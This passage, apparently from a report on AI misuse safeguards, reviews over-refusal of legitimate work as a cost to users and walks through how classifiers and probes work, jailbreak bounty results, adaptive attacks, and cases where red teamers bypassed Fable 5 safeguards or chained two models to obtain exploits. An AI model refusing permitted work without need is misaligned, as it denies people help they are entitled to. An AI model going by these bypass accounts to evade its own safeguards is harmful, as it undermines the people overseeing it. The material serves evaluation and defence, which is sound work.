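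*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turns such rules into filters. A language model with no refusal training writes requests that cover every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add harmless conversations so that the classifiers learn what not to block, and fine-tune language models on the whole collection. If a new danger emerges, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

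The first version had two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. After each token the model produced, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more answers to innocent users, so the rate of attacks caught is hard to interpret without the rate of innocent users blocked, and vice versa.

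The published results for this first version come from two systems. The first was a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it over two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Of those invited, 183 took an active part, and they spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it, based on usage logs. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with about as much detail as the unguarded model. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be a practical product.

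One reported case at first looked like a universal jailbreak but came from an error in the surrounding software, which let some text reach the user after the classifier had flagged it. The safeguard failed even though the classifier worked, which is a good reason to test the complete product as well as its parts.

The second system was practical to deploy. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. At first, though, the only evidence of its strength came from automated testing, in which the success rate of the 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%.

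In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Then four people did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. In some ways the task was easier for participants than it would be for a criminal, because an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not fix any weaknesses during the week. But a criminal could keep trying for longer than seven days.

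### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing exposed more weaknesses in the design with two separate classifiers. Some answers look harmless alone and are recognisably harmful only when read with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together as the answer is generated. Red teamers' attempts exposed serious weaknesses in it about half as often, but it took 50% more compute to run.

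To reduce the compute needed, the researchers arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, roughly a tenth of the traffic, to a larger and more accurate one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a check by the larger one. With this cascade and other engineering improvements, the system used less than a fifth of the compute that the exchange classifier alone required.

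The last addition was a probe, which reads the model's own internal activations. These are the numbers that a neural network computes in each of its layers as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* and *b* are the learned numbers, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

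Each example used to train a probe has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token, including those in the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns harmful. The researchers dealt with this by averaging the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger the probe, and by weighting the training towards the tokens with the highest harm scores. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teaming, the probe was nearly as good at catching attacks as the larger of the two separate classifiers. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

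The probe and a separate classifier also had less overlap in their mistakes than two separate classifiers did, which makes the probe and classifier worth combining. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (oldest design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Share of live traffic refused |
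|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

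It is less clear how much the system reduced refusals. Over a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background, it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the year before. But the company's own rebuild of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures also may not be comparable, because the first was an increase in refusals across a sample of conversations and the second is the share of all queries flagged.

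### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final design over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that passed all eight target questions about CBRN weapons. A language model had prepared a marking scheme for each question from an unguarded model's answers, and an attack passed a question if its answer earned at least half the unguarded model's marks.

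An attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". The red teamers found one after 30 hours of work, and it worked on six or seven questions. The table's rate of 0.00505 per thousand queries is this one discovery divided by 198 thousand queries. It measures how often red teamers found a serious weakness, not how often the attack works.

The figures are good evidence that the final design is about as strong as its predecessors while using a small fraction of the computation, but weaker evidence that it is stronger, because red teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in it. If the final design were exactly as weak as the oldest one, red teamers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 independent attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the cascade without a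 probe, they would find one or none about half the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the prize rules between tests, which makes the results harder to compare.

The result also depends on who was attacking. Participants in the bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either. But expert red teamers outside the programme did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote. The 1,736 hours are therefore evidence mainly about the kind of people who enter such programmes, for prizes of up to $35,000.

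Attackers who get past the safeguards may receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks on a benchmark of very difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This loss gives some protection, but it is unreliable. Because it varied so much between the two attacks, the researchers expect that attackers could find others that reduce performance less.

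### The cost of blocking too much

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most often. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, but a virologist may do so all day. A system that blocks one query in 2,000 overall could still block enough of the virologist's queries to be useless to them.

Anthropic restricted legitimate use much more when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days before a temporary shutdown that Quartz (2026) reported. The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and its classifiers could not yet distinguish dangerous biology queries from others precisely enough, so it blocked almost all of them. When a classifier fired, the system passed the request to an older, less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for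 public use* reports the company's figure that all the safeguards together activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. In its launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users' harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

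Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the original decision by arguing that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. After the launch, the company rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August 2026, it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

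A classifier can trigger less often because it has become better at telling requests apart or because the company has decided to allow more, so an 85% fall in fallbacks does not mean that accuracy improved by 85%. Anthropic's account suggests mostly the first explanation, and says the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. To judge the trade-off, an outsider would need the share of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers caught on the same test.

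For the next model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session by the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding product, and attributes part of the reduction to a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. The announcement also gives a rough measure of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding benchmark, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9%.

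Over-refusal may also reduce safety. People who find a guarded model useless for their work can switch to another, which may be an open-weight model with hardly any safeguards.

### What remains for open-weight models

Open models are an alternative to closed ones, and they are improving quickly. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two on cyberattack skills, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open models performed about as well as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The 4-month figure comes from the short tasks and the 7-month figure from the simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The estimate covers only cyber skills and does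 not show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

AISI also found that its tests of these open models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". Another open model, Kimi K3, has since overtaken the best of them. Its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work when AISI and its American counterpart tested the model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

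Of the five practices in GovAI's survey, only data filtering and the techniques applied after the main training change the model itself, so only these can stay in place when the weights are shared. Their value depends on tamper resistance, or how much effort it takes to undo them. Researchers measure this by retraining a protected model on the missing material and recording how long it takes to match an unprotected one.

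Models trained on filtered data withstood retraining far better than those protected by any other method O'Brien and colleagues compared. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against a wider range of attacks than either method alone, but not against all of them.

The filter's resistance is much less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing it would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and put more hope in the difficulty of getting that text. The harmless stand-in datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dataset of real weapons knowledge might be even harder to assemble. If so, the main obstacle for an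 attacker is getting the expertise and data, and nobody has measured well how hard that is.

For some specialised models, the data needed to undo filtering is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. They left viral proteins out of some models' training data and compared the results at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect was larger in bigger models. But the missing sequences are in public databases, and retraining even the largest model on them restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing.

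In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Using the models that O'Brien's team had released, they found that a change requiring little compute could erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage while leaving its behaviour on release exactly the same. After 293 training updates, the altered filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, and the unfiltered model 68.9%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add "little to no" tamper resistance.

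That may go too far. On questions that the models had not seen in retraining, the altered filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so part of the advantage may have survived, although with three runs of each the difference could be due to chance. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps of the original experiment. But the result shows that a resistance figure holds only for the attacks tested.

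Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering in *DETER*. They pretrained models on filtered text and regularly interrupted the process with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which is only a guess, a computing cost of $100 would become $2,000. That might deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

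*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a known set of parameters so that the developer can delete them afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run could then yield a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else.

A developer of open-weight models could make a checkable promise about any of these methods by stating how much computing, data and skill a red team would need to restore the missing ability. The developer would have to test this with a red team before release and leave a wide margin for easier attacks that someone finds later.

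## Controlling access and responding to abuse

Some requests are harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and the text alone does not show which. A security team testing its own bank's network does much the same work as a gang breaking into it. Anthropic calls such work "high-risk dual use" and argues that the two cases differ in context, namely who is doing the work and with whose permission. A user can claim to have permission, but the model cannot check. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

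Developers who host their own models can therefore also check who their users are, monitor what they do over time, close their accounts, and invite outsiders to report weaknesses.

### Identity checks and the price of a new account

Light identity checks confirm that someone controls a phone number or payment card, while heavier ones require an official document or an investigation of the organisation behind the account. OpenAI verifies individual security researchers automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Google examines an applicant organisation's security history and ethical record, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

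These checks cover only what the developer thought to ask about. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Anthropic's two newest models. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

An outsider could ask how much a banned user must spend to come back. If a new account costs *c* and yields *n* useful answers before the next ban, a project that needs *N* answers costs about *cN*/*n*. To use invented figures, if an account costs $30 and yields 10 answers, an attacker who needs 500 answers must buy 50 accounts for $1,500. Monitoring that caught the attacker after 5 answers instead of 10 would double that cost, and so would identity checks that doubled the price of an account. The two measures therefore strengthen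 each other, and either is weak if the other is very poor.

A red team could measure *c* directly by trying to return after each ban and recording the money and hours it spent. The team should be allowed to borrow or buy accounts that other people opened, since real attackers can.

### One model at two levels of access

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had started that project in April to give organisations that secure critical software access to an earlier Mythos model. A week before the launch, it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new members.

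Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor). Flagged requests went to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system notified the user. Anthropic later used this fallback to argue that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently throughout its tests of cyber ability. That argument applies only to requests that trigger the classifiers, since someone with a working jailbreak would still reach the stronger model.

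Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but this figure is hard to interpret because a session can contain one request or hundreds. If every session had 50 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 4.9% of sessions would be affected. The same session rate would mean that the safeguards blocked nearly one request in twenty if every session had only one request. To interpret the figure, outsiders would need the rate per request and an estimate of how many blocked requests were harmful.

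Anthropic lifts only some safeguards for vetted users. Security partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while for biologists Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. This limits the damage if Anthropic misjudges a user or someone steals the account.

Anthropic kept the two levels in version 5.1, whose system card is dated 1 September 2026:

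| Version | Who can use it | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 | Most requests go to Opus 4.8 at launch |
| Mythos 5 for security | Glasswing partners | Safeguards lifted | Safeguards stay |
| Mythos 5 for biology (planned at launch) | Selected life scientists | Safeguards stay | Safeguards lifted |
| Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Can look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs | Same safeguards as Fable 5 |
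| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations | Looser safeguards for those vetted for security work | Looser safeguards for those vetted for life sciences |

The new permission in Fable 5.1 is based on a guess about who is asking. Source code is the text that programmers write, and compiled programs are what they ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that people who search compiled programs for flaws are more often attackers, because attackers lack the source code. This is a sensible rule of thumb for a company's private code, but it works less well for open-source software, which attackers can also read. Anthropic responds that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws has long helped defenders more than attackers.

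In July, however, the company still aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not. By September, it was letting all Fable 5.1 users search source code. Claims about what the public can get from Fable should therefore include the version number.

Anthropic also offers the stronger model inside a narrow product. Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review, and every customer on the Enterprise plan can use it. These customers benefit from the model's skill but cannot give it arbitrary tasks, so Anthropic needs to know less about them.

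The arrangement was still in place in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model, with Fable open to all and Mythos open to organisations that apply and pass the company's checks.

### Trusted access at three companies

In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security teams to form an expanded Cyber Verification Program. It has three tiers, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. The Red Team tier adds authorised attempts to break into systems. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group of organisations authorised to test things like power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government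 jointly vet each member of this tier.

In February, OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Two months later it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled programs. OpenAI has also published an example of how a later model, GPT-5.5, responds when an ordinary user and a trusted user each ask for a working attack on a publicly known flaw. The ordinary user gets a warning or a refusal, with an offer of defensive help such as a tool to check for the flaw. The trusted user gets a demonstration of the attack to run against a test server.

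Google launched its Fairwind Program in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a way to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. The program combines a Gemini model specialised for security with software that writes and checks repairs.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get in | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record; organisations only for the Red Team tier | Individuals and teams | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms and other organisations |
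| Main check | Differs by tier | Identity verification | Background check on the organisation |
| Size the company has given | About 200 organisations in Glasswing (June 2026) | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (plan, April 2026) | More than 650 partners (September 2026) |

The programmes' sizes are not comparable, because one partner could be a small company or a ministry with hundreds of analysts, and OpenAI's figures describe what it planned. A more useful disclosure would give the number of people with access in each tier, the kind of employer they have, how many applicants the company turned down and how many members it later removed. If a programme has never removed anyone, it may have chosen its members very well or it may not be monitoring them.

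Google's published rules are the most detailed on what happens after admission. Partners may give access only to their internal security staff, must track how those employees use the model, and may not share or resell it. They must also use a login method that resists phishing, in which a fake website captures someone's credentials. This matters more here because a vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. An auditor could check compliance with most of these rules using a partner's records, but Google relies on the partner to keep those records honestly.

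All three companies shut out some people with good reasons to want access. A self-employed penetration tester, whom clients pay to try to break into their systems, cannot join Anthropic's Red Team tier. A talented student with no record of reporting flaws may struggle to join even the Defense tier. OpenAI is more open to individuals, but verifying someone's identity gives little evidence of what they intend to do.

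Organisations also lobby the companies because the companies choose who gets access. They spent two months pressing Anthropic for access to its first Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was deliberately conservative at launch. Anthropic has since opened applications and let unvetted users do more. OpenAI says it wants its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

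Excluding capable defenders does harm if the models are as useful as the companies report. Anthropic says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and the company thinks the true total is at least five times higher. Even if the survey overstates the number, a capable defender without access is probably missing flaws that somebody else could find.

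Governments have also started to make some of these choices. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". By September, the White House had a "trusted partner" programme for early access to advanced models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about it. Government vetting could give outsiders a second opinion on a company's choices, but only if the criteria are public.

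### Monitoring and the customers who want no logs

A system that monitors use across conversations records requests and answers, searches them for suspicious patterns, and alerts someone who can investigate. Outsiders could ask how long it takes to get from the first harmful exchange to the alert, and from the alert to the ban. They should also ask how many harmful answers the user got before the ban, since an automated agent can do in an hour what would take a person a week of typing questions.

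A developer cannot search records it has not kept. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, buy access on zero data retention terms, under which the developer analyses their requests and then discards them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days' retention for all traffic on models of that class, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says this did not affect ordinary consumer accounts, because it already kept their conversations.

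The company promised not to train models on the business data, to log every time a person viewed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. An auditor with access to the logs could check all three promises. The 30-day limit protects privacy but also limits detection. If someone asked one dangerous question every six weeks, each question would be deleted before the next arrived, so the developer could not connect them unless it had noted that the first looked suspicious.

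OpenAI tried to avoid the conflict with a system it calls Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that customers can keep the data on their own computers or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys that the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the text. OpenAI justifies keeping any context by arguing that risks often emerge over time rather than in a single exchange.

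Anthropic has announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, its alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This should work well against a rogue employee at an honest company, but it offers no obvious protection if the customer is itself the attacker or never assigns anyone to read the alerts. OpenAI's design handles dishonest customers better, if the signal gives OpenAI enough information to act on.

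Anthropic's system was not yet available in November 2026. Until it is, some members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. So a few organisations can use the company's most capable security model with both looser safeguards and no stored records, though Anthropic's vetting of them compensates somewhat. The company could disclose how many organisations have this exception without revealing confidential information.

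### What a count of bans leaves out

A developer can warn, suspend or ban a user, and can also refer the case to the authorities, who can pursue the person behind the account. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government "quickly" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show government partners its threat reports before publication. It did not define "quickly". If Anthropic published the number of referrals and the median time from detection to referral, outsiders could better judge whether it was keeping its promise.

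Threat reports describe misuse that a developer has detected, and they are useful for learning what attackers try. Neither these reports nor ban totals can show how much misuse the developer missed. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for attempted cyberattacks. It may have caught 90% of about 1,100 attackers or 10% of 10,000. If the number of bans doubles the next year, attacks may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding them. If the number falls, there may be fewer attacks, or the company may be missing more of them, perhaps because attackers have learned to hide.

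Appeals give an incomplete count of a company's mistakes. If a company restored 5 of 1,000 banned accounts on appeal, the true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.5%, because some innocent people will not appeal. Appeals also can't reveal attackers whom the company never banned.

An outside tester could estimate how much misuse a developer misses by planting accounts. With the developer's permission, but without its monitoring staff knowing which accounts to look for, the tester would run 50 accounts that imitate misuse and count how many the developer caught. If it caught 45, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 79% to 96%. The test would also measure time to detection and time to ban. Its main weakness is that real attackers may behave in ways the tester did not think of.

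Another way to estimate the total number of abusive accounts is to compare two sources. If monitoring finds 80 abusive accounts and outsiders report 50, with 40 on both lists, then monitoring caught 80% of the accounts that outsiders reported. If it caught the same share of all abusive accounts, the total would be about 100. This estimate will be too low if careful attackers tend to escape both sources.

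Spreading work over several accounts makes each one look less suspicious, but developers can link accounts that share payment details, devices or habits. They can do much less about someone who also uses another company's model. In one outside test of Fable 5.1, red teamers produced working exploits in four sessions, each time with the help of a second, less capable model. Fable 5.1 answered only requests of kinds that Anthropic's policy allows. Anthropic replies that the second model supplied the critical steps and that weaker models could probably achieve comparable results unaided.

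That point about how much Fable 5.1 added is fair, but it does not help with detection, since each company would see only its own part of the work. If the second model were an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, no company would see that part. The Frontier Model Forum lists information sharing and early warning systems among the measures developers can support, and these might help when both models are hosted. A useful figure would be the number of investigations that began with a warning from another company.

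### Bug bounties and patches

A bug bounty gives people who find a weakness a reason not to sell or publish it. Anthropic ran one before the launch of Fable 5 and, after the June shutdown, opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. A bounty's value as a safeguard depends more on what happens to the reports than on how many people take part. Outsiders could ask how many reports the company confirmed and how long each fix took.

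Hosted models have an advantage here over ordinary software because the developer can deploy a better classifier for every user at once, without anyone having to install anything.

The shutdown of Fable 5 gives a rare public view of how a developer patches a safeguard. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, it imposed the export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced on 30 June that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The announcement came 18 days after the order, but attackers could not use the delay because the model was offline throughout.

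The 99% figure applies to that specific technique. Outsiders would also want to know how well the classifier handles variations on it, because an attacker whose method stops working will try something similar. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic disputed that the weakness was serious. In its tests, many less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It complained that companies and governments had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

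The draft scale rates jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. The score combines how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other features. Reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it.

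Two of these qualities can change after the first assessment. A secret technique becomes easy to find once somebody posts it online, and a unique ability may become common within months. A company that used the scale to decide what to fix first would need to regrade old reports periodically.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures "immediately" once it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The promise is stronger than most, but the company has set no limit on how long confirmation may take. Outsiders could check the promise if it set separate deadlines, counted from when the report arrives, for grading the jailbreak, limiting the damage and deploying the final fix. Going by Anthropic's own account, the Amazon finding would rank at or near the bottom of the draft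 severity scale, yet it led to every user losing access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

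## How the strength of a safeguard is measured

Anthropic's 99% figure for its patched classifier covered a single known technique. A government or a customer would rather know how hard it is for a capable person to get dangerous help from the model by any method. Nobody can measure this directly, so testers use proxies, and the same safeguard can look strong on one proxy and weak on another.

### From a usage rule to a test

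Usage policies mostly tell users what not to do. A company can forbid cyberattacks in its policy and still offer a model that helps anyone who ignores the rule. The AI Security Institute therefore begins its five-step process for evaluating safeguards by turning the rule into a requirement on the developer. In this example, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The institute recommends that the developer also state which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop and what it assumes about them.

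Without those additions nobody could test the requirement, because no safeguard stops every conceivable user. A hypothetical version might read: "Safeguards must prevent a person with two years of programming experience, $2,000 and one month from getting the model to write working ransomware, assuming the person can open a new account after each ban." A tester can recruit people who fit this description, give them the money and the month, and check on an isolated machine whether any program they obtain works. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming research has neglected this kind of groundwork, and that testers should prioritise realistic attackers and put clear product safety specifications ahead of abstract ethical principles.

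In the second step, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. The list determines what a fair test must include. If the developer relies on banning people, for example, the testers have to face bans too.

The third step is to document evidence that the safeguards work. The institute mentions red teaming of the whole system or of single components, tests on existing sets of requests, and automated attacks by other AI systems. It wants third parties to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

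Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The institute suggests asking outsiders to criticize this justification and publishing it, with redactions where necessary.

The order is useful because a developer that writes down its requirement before the test cannot quietly relax that requirement after a bad result. But the process does not specify how strict the requirement should be, so a developer could complete all five steps honestly and still have weak safeguards.

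### What testers count

Six measures supply most of the evidence for the third step.

| Measure | What it indicates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a fixed set of harmful requests | How often the safeguard fails against known requests and attacks | Attacks that someone designs for this particular safeguard |
| Success rate against an attacker who adapts | How often it fails once attackers respond to it | Attackers with more skill or patience than the testers |
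| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | What it costs to find a serious weakness | The much lower cost of copying it |
| Vulnerabilities found per unit of effort | How common weaknesses are | How much harm a single one could do |
| Quality of the harmful answer compared with an unprotected model | How much a jailbreak damages the model's abilities | Whether the attacker could act on the answer |
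| Over-refusal | What the safeguard costs honest users | How well it stops attackers |

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. It is easy to calculate on a fixed set of requests, and a developer can recalculate it for every new version of a model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from the data company Scale AI on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The strongest open-weight model gave prohibited help on 44% of the prompts. The closed frontier models all did so on fewer than 16%, and the best two on fewer than 1%.

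A failure rate of 44% is clearly bad, since a criminal could send similar prompts. A rate under 1% is harder to interpret, because the model may be robust in general or may have learned to handle only prompts like these. MLCommons, an industry consortium, warns that its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses single artificial prompts and no sustained conversations, and that a good grade means low risk relative to other available models, not the absence of risk.

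The average can also hide how much an attacker gains by trying several versions of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two additional figures. Variant sensitivity compares the best version's success rate with the average:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack succeeds. Suppose testers try five versions on the same 100 requests, and each version succeeds on 20. The best and mean rates are both 20%, and the variant sensitivity is zero, even if each version succeeds on a different 20 requests. In that case union coverage is 100%, so someone who tries all five versions can get an answer to every request.

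The weakness of fixed tests is clearest when they are compared with tests in which the attacker responds to the defence. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a broad set of recent defences with reported attack success rates near zero on fixed tests. Attackers who adapted to each defence's design got past them more than 90% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of cases, while human red teamers collectively succeeded in all of them. A case counted as a success if anyone in the group succeeded, so the 100% does not describe a typical member. It is still the more relevant number for a developer whose model is open to everyone.

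### Hours, dollars and weaknesses

When adaptive attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time, the success rate no longer separates good safeguards from poor ones, because it does not reflect how long the attackers needed. Testers therefore also record the expert hours a team spends before finding a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that this figure rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months of testing by UK AISI. Expert hours are one measure of the resources needed to evade a safeguard, and UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* connects those resources to a wider argument about risk.

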